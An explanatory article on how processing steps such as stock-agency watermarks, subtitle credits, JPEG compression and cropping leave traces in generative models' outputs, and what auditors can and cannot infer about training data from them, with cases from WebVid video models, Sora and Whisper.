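# What preprocessing traces reveal about a model's training data

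## What is a preprocessing trace, and how does it get into a model?

A *preprocessing trace* is a regularity that a processing step leaves in training data and that someone can detect in a model trained on that data. Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images, audio or video. Before training, people and programs compress the videos, shrink the images, extract the text from web pages, remove names and discard whatever looks bad. Some of these steps leave a regular mark on the data, such as a logo in the same place on every clip. A model trained on enough marked data will often reproduce the mark in its output.

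Traces matter mostly to people outside the company that built the model, because they rarely have better evidence of what it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel (2024) point out in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* that developers often do not disclose their training data. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) lists the training data of fifteen image generators, but gives it as "Unknown" for two of them, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Nvidia's eDiff-I. An auditor (someone outside the developer who tests a model to learn what it was trained on) therefore has to infer the training data from the model's behavior.

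An auditor might hope to use a trace to show any of three things. The weakest is that the training data went through a certain kind of processing. It is harder to show that the developer used material from a certain *source*, meaning the organization or site it came from, such as a stock agency or a hospital. It is harder still to show that the developer used one particular item, or one particular *corpus*, a named collection that somebody assembled for training. An auditor can easily mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence of the third, and the best protection is to know who does what to the data.

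### One clip, from camera to model

WebVid-10M, a corpus of about ten million short captioned videos, includes an eleven-second clip called "Aerial shot winter forest". The clip's maker uploaded it to Shutterstock, an agency that sells stock footage for contributors. These uploads can be high quality. According to Shutterstock's *What are the technical requirements for video?*, the agency accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds in files of up to 10 gigabytes, at resolutions up to slightly above 4K.

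The agency then puts a second, much lower-quality version on its website for buyers to view before they pay. This preview is small and carries a watermark. *Make Pixels Dance* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives the predominant size in WebVid-10M as 336 by 596 pixels, about one forty-first of the pixels in a 3840 by 2160 upload. The agency has therefore already left two marks, the visible logo and the loss of detail from shrinking and compressing.

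The corpus builder comes next. *Frozen in Time* (Bain, Nagrani and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of WebVid, with 2.5 million clips, and described the method as scraping the web. For *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, Willison (2022) loaded the larger version's list of links into a database and found that all of them led to Shutterstock, apparently to the free previews. Checks like this depend on the list staying public. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that the WebVid links may have been unavailable since February 2024, when Shutterstock asked for their removal.

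Corpus builders now process their material much more. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes a video corpus that comes mostly from YouTube. For the captioned part, the builders discarded videos shorter than 10 seconds or longer than 30 minutes, split the rest wherever the picture changed sharply, and removed segments in which nothing moved. A model then captioned each clip in 20 words or less. These choices shape what a model trained on the clips can learn, because the clips contain hardly any still shots and few cuts, and the captions all have the length and phrasing of one captioning model.

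The model's developer is the last to process the clips. Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance first trained their video model PixelDance on WebVid-10M at 256 by 256 pixels, so they had to fit wide frames into a square. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to do this for images, which is to shrink the picture until its shorter side fits and then crop the longer side at a random position. This would remove about 44% of the forest preview's width. Other developers do more. The pipeline in the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) crops black borders off each clip and compresses it again. The one in *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) removes black bars and fixed overlays, rescales the picture and limits the frame rate in a single re-encoding.

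These late steps also leave traces. Podell and colleagues blame random cropping for a familiar fault of earlier Stable Diffusion models, which drew cats with the tops of their heads missing. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports people without heads or feet and also attributes this to cropping. *BLENDER* (2026) supports the explanation with a direct comparison, in which Stable Diffusion models trained on crops that truncate objects generate truncated objects, while careful cropping around the whole object prevents this.

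A mark can point to the source if the source added it, or to the corpus if the corpus builder added it. If the developer added the mark, it can point only to the developer's own pipeline and doesn't show where the material came from.

| Step | Who performs it | Trace | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking the preview | Source (the agency) | A logo in a regular place | The source |
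| Shrinking and compressing the preview | Source (the agency) | Lost detail, compression patterns | The source, but weakly, since many sites do the same |
| Selecting, splitting and captioning clips | Corpus builder | Typical clip lengths, missing kinds of shot, caption style | The corpus |
| Cropping, resizing and re-encoding | Developer | Cut-off heads and objects, blur | The developer's pipeline only |

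The rule limits what a mark can show, and many marks show much less than it allows. Small compressed previews, unlike an agency's logo, could come from any of thousands of websites. The same step can also happen at two different stages. Hochlehnert and colleagues used PySceneDetect to split videos at scene changes when they built their corpus, and the LongCat developers used it for the same purpose when they prepared their data. If a video model never produces a cut in the middle of a clip, an auditor cannot tell from that alone who removed the cuts. Sometimes a model's developers are also corpus builders, as the Motif developers were when they ran one pipeline over public datasets and an internal collection from the web.

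A model that doesn't reproduce a watermark may still have been trained on stock footage. Shutterstock's *Photo and Video Quality Requirements* describes a second route into training, in which the agency also offers contributors' clips for "data licensing" unless the contributors opt out. A developer that paid for the forest clip would presumably receive a file without the logo, so its model would have no logo to reproduce.

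### Why a generative model keeps the mark

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, meaning which things occur in it and how often. Ordinary training treats a scene and the logo on top of it the same way, as patterns of pixels for the model to learn.

A little arithmetic shows why the frequency carries over. Suppose a share *p* of the training items carries a mark, and the model gives probability *q* to producing it. A standard way to train a model is to penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually occurred. Its average penalty for the mark is then

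−*p* · ln *q* − (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model that never drew the logo would pay heavily on every marked clip, and a model that always drew it would pay on every clean one. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and video by removing noise step by step, train on a different penalty, but a perfectly trained one would also sample from the distribution of its data. So a mark on a share *p* of the items should appear in roughly a share *p* of unprompted outputs.

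Mansour and Heckel measured something close to this in text. They used two language models with public training mixtures, one trained on four kinds of data (books, code, web pages and Wikipedia) and the other on seven. They prompted each model with a single random token (a word or piece of a word) and collected 2,048 texts per model. A classifier trained on the original data then sorted the texts by the kind of data they resembled. The resulting shares were close to the true mixture for most kinds. The main error was confusion between general web pages and C4, which is unsurprising because C4 is a web corpus drawn from the same crawl.

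A prompt can change how often a trace appears, because it restricts the output to one part of the distribution the model learned. Take an invented corpus of 10 million clips in which 200,000, or 2%, carry an agency's logo. Suppose 100,000 of the clips have captions of the form "aerial shot of" some place, and 60% of those carry the logo. An auditor who generates 1,000 videos should see the logo about 20 times without a prompt and about 600 times with "aerial shot of" prompts. This difference matters most when the auditor can generate only a few videos. To have a 95% chance of seeing the logo at least once, the auditor needs 149 unprompted videos but only 4 with this kind of prompt. The overall rate is still only 2% because the aerial clips are just 1% of the corpus and contribute 0.6 percentage points. The other 99% of clips, of which about 1.4% carry the logo, contribute the rest.

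Results in *GRADE* (2024) suggest that an auditor does best with prompts that look like the captions of the marked items. The support is by analogy, because the paper studies properties of objects and not processing marks. It compares how often an attribute, such as a round shape for a cookie, occurs in the LAION image corpora and in the outputs of three Stable Diffusion models trained on them, when the caption or prompt doesn't specify the attribute. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies was 0.73 to 0.88 with captions taken from the corpora and 0.61 to 0.72 with newly written prompts.

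A mark's share of the outputs only approximately matches its share of the training data, so an auditor who finds a logo in 2% of outputs can't conclude that 2% of the data carried it. *DIMCIM* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.85 between the skew of attributes in a training set and in the model's default outputs, but there are odd exceptions. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training images, yet the model's birds mostly perched. A setting called guidance, which pushes each output harder toward the prompt, distorts the shares further. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered the study's score for balance among attributes from 0.839 to 0.802. If marks behave like other attributes, a rare one may show up less often in the outputs than in the data. Later training can also change these shares. The Motif developers twice trained their model further on a hand-picked subset to shift its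 outputs toward the best of the data, and a mark absent from such a subset should appear less often.

A model can learn a trace without storing any single clip. *Memorization* means that a model can reproduce a particular training item closely enough for someone to recognize it, and it is evidence about that item. A trace comes from features that many items share. For example, a model can put an agency's logo over a scene that nobody filmed. The logo would be good evidence that the training data contained marked clips, but no evidence about which ones. If the builder of the invented corpus had left out one marked clip, the model would have learned the same logo from the other 199,999.

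### When a trace is usable

Three conditions have to hold before an auditor can do anything with a trace.

A trace has to survive later processing to get into a model. The logo on the forest clip reached models trained on WebVid, but it might not get through a current pipeline. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) scores five frames of each scene for watermarks and drops the scenes that score too high. *MoGA* (2025) crops footage to the largest area that leaves out watermarks and subtitles. Cropping removes the agency's mark, which could have identified the source, but keeps the footage in a tighter framing, which is evidence about the pipeline.

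A trace must also survive any processing after generation. Corvi and colleagues processed Stable Diffusion images much as social networks process uploads, then looked for the generator's own statistical patterns. Strong JPEG compression hid them completely. An auditor who uses images found online may therefore be studying the website's compression instead of the model's training data, so getting outputs directly from the model is much safer.

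The mark also has to be regular enough for a model to learn. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in bedroom pictures made by two diffusion models and traced it to the training set, a collection of bedroom photographs that all had a JPEG quality setting of 75. The same two kinds of model did not reproduce the grid when trained on ImageNet, a much more varied collection where it is barely visible on average. This suggests that the grid came from the data rather than the type of model. Compression can therefore be present in nearly every training image and still leave no detectable trace in a model's outputs if the images do not share a pattern.

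Some watermarks vary on purpose. Shutterstock's *About the Updated Watermark* explains that the design on still-image previews differs slightly on each image and includes the contributor's name, to hinder software that removes watermarks in bulk. A model would probably learn the parts that stay the same, such as the agency's name, and blur the parts that change. That is enough for an auditor to identify the agency, but probably not the photographer.

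Finally, the auditor has to be able to make the trace appear. Zeng and colleagues report that training on WebVid, whose clips are all watermarked, puts watermarks in all the generated videos. They were surprised that adding 500,000 clean clips, under 5% of the combined video data, was enough for PixelDance to produce clean videos when the starting image was clean. An auditor who supplied only clean starting images could easily conclude that the model had not been trained on watermarked videos. Cropping traces in SDXL, Podell and colleagues' image model, also depend on how the model is used. During training, the model receives the position of each crop as an extra input. In normal use that input is set to zero, and objects come out whole. Someone who can change the setting can bring the cut-off heads back, but an ordinary user of a website built on the model probably can't change it.

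### Access, and two neighboring methods

How much an auditor can find therefore depends on the kind of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to detect a logo, but subtler traces can be harder to detect because the developer decides what kind of input the model will respond to. Mansour and Heckel's single-token method works on models that simply continue a text. Chat models tend to answer a single token with an offer of help, so the researchers had to prompt them with a set of ordinary user requests instead.

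Some interfaces also return probabilities, typically the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor can then check how probable a suspicious phrase is under the model without waiting for it to appear in the output by chance. A few interfaces expose other internal values, such as the embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input.

An auditor who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, can run the model at any setting and compare it with other versions of itself. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) examines models that were trained further on documents written by another AI model, which repeatedly used the same fictional character. By amplifying what the extra training had changed, the researchers recovered the character from the weights, along with the facts that the documents were meant to teach. The character is a trace because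 it was an accident of how the corpus was produced.

Two other methods are also used to investigate what a model was trained on, and they often appear alongside traces. *Membership inference* tests whether one item, such as a photograph or article, was in the training set. It usually relies on models' tendency to do slightly better on items they trained on, for example by giving them a higher probability. The difference for any one item is often tiny.

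*Dataset inference* tests whether a developer used a whole collection by combining weak signals from many of its items. It normally needs a *held-out set* of comparable items that the auditor knows were not in the training data, to show what the signals look like for unused data. A related test in *Have I Seen You?* (2026) scores candidate face datasets by how a model embeds their images. It clearly picked out the synthetic datasets that the models had trained on. It did less well at identifying the real photographs behind the synthetic faces, getting 6 out of 11 right.

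Both methods require the auditor to already have the suspected item or collection, but an auditor can notice a trace without suspecting anything beforehand. For example, someone who has never heard of WebVid can see an agency's logo in a generated video and know which agency to ask about.

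## What do watermarks, logos and credits in a model's output show?

Models with public training data are the best starting point, because an auditor can compare a mark in their output with the data. Several research groups trained video models on WebVid-10M, the corpus of Shutterstock previews, and described the models' output.

### Shutterstock's logo in video models

*I2V-Adapter* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that WebVid's watermarks "inevitably appear in the generated videos". *VideoBooth* (2023) reports the same of its own model. *SEINE* (2023), whose model was trained only partly on WebVid, mentions only a chance of a watermark. This difference is roughly what we would expect if the share of outputs with a watermark follows the share of training data with one, but none of the three papers counts the watermarked videos.

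A logo can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention stock footage. The failure cases in *SEINE* include an autumn lake and a panda on a swing. Once the logo appears, it stays for the whole video, as it does in stock previews, so an auditor should count each marked video, not each frame, as one observation. The same model can also fill in the frames between two user-supplied images. If those images carry a watermark, the new frames will probably carry it too, and the mark is then evidence about the user's images rather than the training data.

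Groups that changed the training data provide better evidence that the data caused the watermark. *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023) removed the watermark by adding a large set of clean clips to the training data. *VideoBooth* removed it by training some extra layers on clean clips from Vimeo.

A developer can filter watermarks out of one part of its training data and still train on them in another. In a description of its video model Make-A-Video that Willison quotes, Meta says it dropped any image with an estimated watermark probability above 0.5. The same passage lists WebVid-10M as training data for the video parts of the model. An auditor who reads that a developer filters for watermarks should therefore ask which part of the data the filter covered.

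Ordinary users noticed the logo too. In *how to remove that watermark!?*, a discussion of the text-to-video model from ModelScope (Alibaba's platform for sharing models), one user guessed that the developers had trained it on Shutterstock images. In another thread, *"shutterstock" in the middle of video*, the user xfoqw reported seeing the word in at least five videos, even after adding "No text, watermark" to the prompt.

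The users could not tell from the name on the screen whether the model had learned it from photographs or video, or which corpus it came from. The design of the mark might help distinguish photographs from video, since Shutterstock's still previews also carry the contributor's name. Identifying the corpus is harder, because anyone could have scraped the same free previews without using WebVid.

A logo like this also suggests that the training images were free previews, since paying customers normally get files without it. Getty Images relied on similar reasoning when it sued over its watermark in pictures from Stable Diffusion. But a logo alone can't show whether the developer had permission, because that depends on contracts that an auditor can't see.

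### Logos in Sora's videos

OpenAI has not said which videos it used to train Sora, its video generator. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) lists only broad categories: public data, mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls; data from partners such as Shutterstock's Pond5; and human feedback. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024), when an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, whether the company had trained Sora on YouTube videos, he replied that AI needs a content ID system for creators.

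In September 2025 the Washington Post tried to infer what OpenAI's Sora was trained on by examining the videos it produced. Slashdot's summary, *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, says the newspaper generated hundreds of videos, mostly with basic requests such as "universal studios intro". In dozens of tests, Sora closely imitated the Netflix series *Wednesday*, the game *Minecraft* and the animated logos of Warner Bros. and DreamWorks, among others. It also produced logos or watermarks of the National Basketball Association, TikTok and the streaming platform Twitch. Gizmodo adds that the *Wednesday* clip matched the show's lettering and that its lead looked a lot like the actor Jenna Ortega.

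These results are not all equally useful to an auditor. The prompt "universal studios intro" asks for a logo, and getting one shows that the model learned the logo from somewhere. But the logo appears in films, trailers, parodies and news reports, so this hardly narrows down the source. The TikTok mark is more interesting because it is a processing mark like Shutterstock's, which TikTok stamps on clips that people download. Its value as evidence depends on the prompt. A TikTok watermark on a video of a dog would be much better evidence than one that appeared when the tester asked for a TikTok video. The summary doesn't give the prompts that produced the mark.

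Even the dog video would not show that OpenAI took anything from TikTok itself, because people repost downloaded clips on other sites with the mark still on them. The *Wednesday* clip has the same problem. As the Post notes, people often upload content to video platforms without the owner's consent, so a convincing imitation doesn't show that the developer got the material from the owner. Netflix and Twitch both said they had no partnership to supply OpenAI with training content, which makes a direct license from either unlikely and leaves trailers, reposts and public datasets as possible routes.

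Joanna Materzynska, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies AI datasets, told the Post that the model "is mimicking the training data". That is a fair reading of the results, but it doesn't answer the question the interviewer asked Lightcap. YouTube doesn't normally put a logo on the videos it hosts, so a model could train on millions of them without learning any YouTube mark.

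The makeup of public video datasets is a better reason than the tests to suspect that Sora was trained on YouTube footage. A study that Materzynska co-authored found that more than 70% of the public video datasets commonly used in AI research contained material scraped from YouTube. OpenAI says that its public data came mostly from standard datasets and web crawls, so Sora's training data seems likely to include some YouTube footage, whatever logos the model draws. The 70% is a share of datasets, though, and doesn't measure how much of the footage in each came from YouTube.

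### The same watermark from two chatbots

In *Dreaming in Watermarks*, a 2026 post from Duke University, Toback describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Gemini got the same prompt and produced exactly the same picture, with the same faint watermark. The picture seems to have shown an aspirin molecule. Toback attributes the match to shared training data, specifically LAION, a family of datasets of captioned images from the web, and credits the explanation to Jessica Nash, a software scientist at Duke.

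The identical picture suggests that both systems reproduced one particular image, which would be a different effect from the one in the WebVid models. Those models learned a logo from millions of clips and drew it over new scenes. If these two image models had each learned a watermark that way, they should have put it on two different pictures of the aspirin molecule, because image generators are partly random and the two models came from different companies.

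They could have done so without any training. Both chatbots can search the web, and if both displayed or copied the same search result, the picture would not be evidence of what either company trained on. A mix-up is also possible, for example if somebody gave one chatbot's picture to the other as a reference. The post doesn't give the prompt or the settings, so a reader can't rule out either explanation.

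Even if both models did memorize the image, LAION is only one possible source. LAION's builders collected links to pictures on public web pages, and any company that crawls the web can find the same pictures. A popular stock illustration may appear on hundreds of pages. A shared image is therefore evidence that two training sets overlapped, but they could overlap without sharing a corpus.

An auditor who finds a logo in the corner of a picture also has to consider whether the AI service added it. Google has put its own visible watermark on AI content. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that users can now remove it, while an invisible mark called SynthID stays. The visible watermark could explain a corner logo in a picture from Gemini, but not the same logo in a picture from ChatGPT.

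The LAION explanation would not be difficult to check. Someone could repeat the prompt many times with web search turned off, find the original picture, and look for it in LAION's lists of links. They could also try the prompt on one model trained on LAION and another trained without it. If the second model drew the same watermark, LAION would not be needed to explain it. Toback reports no such tests but still calls the watermark "proof of a massive, unauthorized web-scrape". The account supports only the much weaker claim that both systems had access to the same image, in training or afterwards.

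### Subtitle credits in Whisper's transcripts

The best evidence about visible marks comes from speech recognition. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-to-text model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text of uneven quality. When a recording contains no speech, the transcript should be empty, but Whisper often outputs text anyway.

Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 sound files without speech. It hallucinated text for 40.3% of them. "Thanks for watching" made up 10.32% of the hallucinated outputs, or about 4.2% of all files. A credit to the subtitling community of Amara.org, which unlike "thanks for watching" names a specific group, made up 0.46% of the hallucinated outputs, or about 0.19% of all files. An auditor using similar sounds would need about 71 files for a 95% chance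 of seeing "thanks for watching" at least once, and about 1,600 for the Amara credit.

The auditor can probably do better by choosing the language. *The Sound of Silence*, a July 2025 blog post, collects reports from Whisper users. One complained that in Arabic, complete silence always comes out as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, one user got a line crediting the subtitles to the public broadcaster ZDF, although another got only "Thank you very much". A Romanian user got a reminder to like and subscribe.

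The users' explanation is that subtitles often end with a credit, which stays on screen while the audio has only music, applause or silence. Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time, so a half-hour program gives it 60 pieces to learn from. Suppose 59 of them contain speech and the last has only music, with the subtitler's credit as its text. The credit then appears in only 1.7% of the pieces, but in every piece without speech. A model trained on many such programs learns that the credit is rare in general but very likely when there is no speech. Silence works here much as the "aerial shot of" prompts did with the invented video corpus.

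Real programs also have quiet stretches in the middle with no subtitles. If the training data had included these with empty transcripts, Whisper should have learned to write nothing. *Swedish Whispers* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that such examples were missing, and its developers added 100 hours of audio without speech to their own training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) offers some support for this hypothesis in a comparison of several versions of the model. OpenAI's turbo version wrote words for 59.5% of silent clips, compared with 16.7% for a version of turbo that a Malaysian group had trained further on a mix that included audio without speech.

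That comparison is imperfect because the Malaysian version also became worse at transcribing real speech. When someone in a clip actually said one of the phrases Whisper tends to produce, the Malaysian version transcribed it 41.1% of the time, against 68.0% for turbo. Zolkepli concludes that the extra training made the model write less in general but didn't teach it to recognize silence. Missing examples are probably part of the reason for the credits, but an auditor mainly needs to know where the words came from.

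The phrases differ a lot here. In the forum thread *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, a user lists credits from one or more transcripts, including Italian lines that name QTSS and Amara.org, and a French line that names Amara.org. The table compares some of the phrases users have reported.

| Phrase (in English) | What it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching" | Nobody | Nearly everything, since countless videos end this way |
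| "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" | A subtitling platform | Which videos, and which site hosted them |
| "Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017" | A broadcaster, its youth channel and a year | Which program, and how OpenAI got the subtitles |
| "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" | A person | Which program, and who published it |

"Thanks for watching" is good evidence of online video, or at least of something people watch, but an auditor can't infer more from it. A model could also assemble such a common phrase from many sources. The ZDF line is stronger evidence because it is long and specific, and it appears at the end of real funk videos, such as a 2017 mathematics lesson. A model is very unlikely to combine the broadcaster's name, the channel's name and a plausible year without having seen them together. The year also helps date the subtitles, which can't be older than the year in their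 credit.

The ZDF line identifies the maker of the subtitles. OpenAI could have taken them from YouTube, the broadcaster's own site or a collection that somebody else assembled. The users quoted in *The Sound of Silence* think it was YouTube, which is plausible because funk publishes there, but the credit would look the same in all three cases. Subtitles credited to Amara.org are even harder to trace, because its volunteers write subtitles for videos that other sites host.

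A transcription model can invent a name that looks like a credit. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in 2023 and found invented text in 1.4% of them. One transcript referred readers to FEMA.gov, the website of the US disaster agency, and another recommended "SnowBibbleDog.com", which Whisper seems to have made up. An auditor who treated every name as a source would have listed this website.

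Repetition is a good way to tell a learned credit from an improvised name, because only a learned credit should come back in the same words for unrelated recordings. The method in *Careless Whisper* is poorly suited to finding credits. Koenecke and colleagues transcribed each recording twice and looked for transcripts that had changed between the runs, since invented text often varies. They could have missed credits that came out identically both times, which would have been the most useful kind for an auditor.

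Other researchers' lists contain both kinds. Zolkepli merged four of them into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Of the 39,476 entries that went on to the next step, 35,594 had been seen only once, and most of those were long fragments with no particular meaning. Yet when Whisper large-v3 transcribed 4,421 real recordings without speech, 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched a phrase on the merged list. These recordings came from a set chosen because a model had failed on them, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Still, Whisper clearly repeats certain phrases, and those are the ones worth tracing.

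Repetition within one recording is much weaker evidence. The forum user found the same QTSS credit 288 times in a row. The lines quoted in the post are exactly 30 seconds apart, the length of audio Whisper processes at once. Whisper probably wrote the credit once for each silent segment, so an auditor should treat the 288 lines as one finding.

An auditor also has to rule out the recording itself as the source of the words. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* gives an example from a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. Whisper's transcript ended with several minutes of repeated requests to subscribe to "my channel", though the broadcast contained nothing of the kind. GDELT Project takes such endings as a sign that Whisper depends on YouTube. They do suggest a video platform, because news programs don't ask for comments "below", but they don't show which one.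 The language may also matter, because Amharic is one of those that Whisper can hardly transcribe at all, according to Zolkepli. Whisper may process speech it can't transcribe much as it processes noise.

A model can also learn a credit from another model's transcripts. Many newer speech models, including Distil-Whisper and models that Nvidia trained on a corpus called Granary, learned from transcripts that Whisper generated. Nvidia's pipeline uses lists for 23 languages to delete known invented phrases, but it misses phrases that aren't on the lists. If one of these models produced the ZDF credit, its developers might have used Whisper's transcripts but not ZDF's subtitles. The credit would still have come from ZDF originally, but it would have reached the model through Whisper.

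### Have visible marks become rarer?

For speech, the improvement has been slow. Zolkepli found that OpenAI's large-v2 wrote words for 85.7% of silent clips, the later large-v3 for 61.9% and turbo for 59.5%. For other sounds without speech, the figures were 98.8%, 89.9% and 80.7%. The test used only 42 silent clips, but 1,168 clips of other sounds. These figures count any words, so they don't show whether named credits have declined.

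Results also depend on the settings. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and OpenAI's software can discard the transcript when this probability is high. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that, with this filter on, large-v3 still produced text for 44.25% of test clips in one collection of everyday sounds and 76.08% in a collection of city noises. The filter may discard the transcripts that contain credits, so an auditor looking for credits should turn it off.

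There is much less evidence for video. The clearest reports of stock-agency logos date from 2023, when research groups used WebVid freely. Developers now drop watermarked scenes or crop the marks out, as the pipelines of Kandinsky 5.0 and MoGA do, so logos are probably rarer in the output of current models. This is an inference from how developers prepare their data, and testing it would require running the same neutral prompts on old and new models and counting the marks.

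Companies also filter what users see, which would distort such a count. OpenAI describes using a customized version of GPT to check Sora's prompts and outputs for third-party content, among other things. It may have filtered Sora 2, the next version, in a similar way. Shortly before Sora 2's release, OpenAI began asking studios whether they wanted to opt out. eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters* argues that this left too little time to retrain the model, so OpenAI more likely blocked certain outputs and left the training data unchanged. A logo can therefore disappear from a service's outputs even though the model can still draw it.

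Outsiders may not get another chance to study Sora, since *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company decided to shut it down. Anybody can download the old versions of Whisper and run them on silence with the filter off, which is a large part of why much more is known about the credits in Whisper's output than about the logos in Sora's.

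## What do compression, resizing and cropping leave in image models?

Compression, resizing and cropping leave traces that are harder to see than a logo and, unlike most logos, don't name an owner. An auditor often has to measure these traces over hundreds of images.

JPEG compression is the best-studied case. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The software rewrites each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, more roughly at lower quality settings. Because it treats each block separately, neighboring blocks no longer quite match at their edges, and these mismatches form a grid. Cameras, editing programs and social networks all use their own settings, so compression details could in principle help identify a source.

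### How to find the grid

Corvi and colleagues provided the founding evidence that a generative model can learn this grid. To find it, they first removed the content of each image *x* by running a denoising program *D* on it and subtracting the result:

*r*(*m*, *n*) = *x*(*m*, *n*) − *D*(*x*)(*m*, *n*).

Here *m* and *n* are a pixel's coordinates, and *r* is the residual, the fine noise that remains. They then calculated the residual's autocorrelation, which measures how well it matches a shifted copy of itself. For a shift of Δ*m* pixels in one direction and Δ*n* in the other, this is

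*R*(Δ*m*, Δ*n*) = ⟨*r*(*m*, *n*) · *r*(*m* + Δ*m*, *n* + Δ*n*)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the average over all pixel positions.

A grid makes *R* large whenever the shift is a multiple of the grid's spacing. Suppose a row of pixels has a residual of 7 at every eighth pixel and −1 everywhere else. If we shift the row by 8 pixels, each 7 lines up with another 7, and the average product is 7. For any shift from 1 to 7 pixels, the average product is −1.

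Real residuals also contain leftover edges and random noise, which match by accident. Corvi and colleagues therefore averaged *R* over 1,000 images from each source. If the accidental matches are independent from image to image, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) and leaves the grid's peaks unchanged. A power spectrum presents the same information by showing how strongly an image varies at each frequency. A grid with lines every 8 pixels produces peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 1/8 of a cycle per pixel.

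Cropping moves the grid but doesn't hide it from this method, because the autocorrelation depends only on the distance between pixels. Resizing is more damaging because it changes the spacing of the grid lines. Shrinking a compressed photograph from 1,024 pixels wide to 256 leaves the lines 2 pixels apart, while shrinking one from 640 to 256 leaves them 3.2 pixels apart. Photographs shrunk by many different factors have no common spacing, so their average may show no grid even if every photograph was once a JPEG.

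### The bedroom pictures

Corvi and colleagues found the grid in bedroom pictures from two kinds of diffusion model, ADM and Latent Diffusion. The models had been trained on LSUN Bedroom, a collection of photographs that were all JPEGs at quality 75. Neither kind produced the grid after training on ImageNet. This suggests that the grid, which at first looked like a sign that the pictures were artificial, came from the JPEG compression of the training photographs.

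ADM's grid is better evidence about the training data than Latent Diffusion's. Latent Diffusion generates a smaller internal version of the picture and then enlarges it, and the enlarging can itself produce a grid. ADM generates pixels directly, so its grid very likely came from the bedroom data.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the two collections differ in subject matter as well. The finding also rests on averaged plots for two collections, with no estimate of how often the method would find a grid that the training data did not contain.

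A model may also copy the compression only in part. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, trained on LSUN church pictures that were also JPEGs at quality 75. The GAN's output scored as the closest match to the real pictures after they compressed it at quality 87. If the GAN had copied the compression fully, compressing its output again should have made the match worse, so the result suggests that it had learned some of the compression artifacts but not all.

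This makes it harder to trace a source through its compression settings. An auditor who estimated the quality setting from such a model's output would probably guess too high, and might then identify the wrong website or camera as the source. Even a correct estimate of 75 would not identify LSUN, because 75 is the default in widely used software.

### Grids that come from the architecture

Many image generators, like Latent Diffusion, use a decoder to enlarge a small internal version of the image, called a latent. If the decoder turns each position in the latent into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, small errors that repeat from patch to patch form a grid with the same spacing as JPEG's. Corvi and colleagues compared three latent diffusion models and found spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4 in the two that enlarge by a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 in the one that enlarges by a factor of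 8.

The researchers attribute the difference to the decoders, and they are probably right about the factor of 4. The peaks in the example with the factor of 8 could come from the decoder, the compression or both, because that model was trained on LSUN churches, the same collection of quality-75 JPEGs that Parmar and colleagues studied.

An auditor can rule out some decoders by looking at more than one shift. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels also repeats every 8, so a decoder with a factor of 4 produces a peak at 8 that could pass for JPEG. The extra peaks at 4 and 12 give it away. With a factor of 8 there are no extra peaks to find, and this is a common factor. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) gives it for the autoencoder of FLUX, a popular family of image models. (An autoencoder is a decoder together with the encoder that produces the latents.)

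Other parts of the architecture can produce grids too. *OP4KSR* (2026) describes a FLUX-based model for enlarging pictures to 4K whose raw output had a grid that repeated every 32 pixels. Its autoencoder shrinks images by a factor of 16, and the model then packs the latent positions into two-by-two blocks, so each block is 32 pixels wide. The location of a grid within the picture doesn't help much in telling whether it came from the architecture or from JPEG compression. *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (2022) finds that traces of a GAN's architecture are consistent across the whole image, and a JPEG grid is also consistent across the whole image.

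The best control is the same architecture trained on uncompressed data. An auditor could take a set of uncompressed photographs, save a copy of each at quality 75, and train one model on the originals and another on the copies. If the grid appears only in the second model's output, the compression caused it. If it appears in both, the architecture is enough to explain it.

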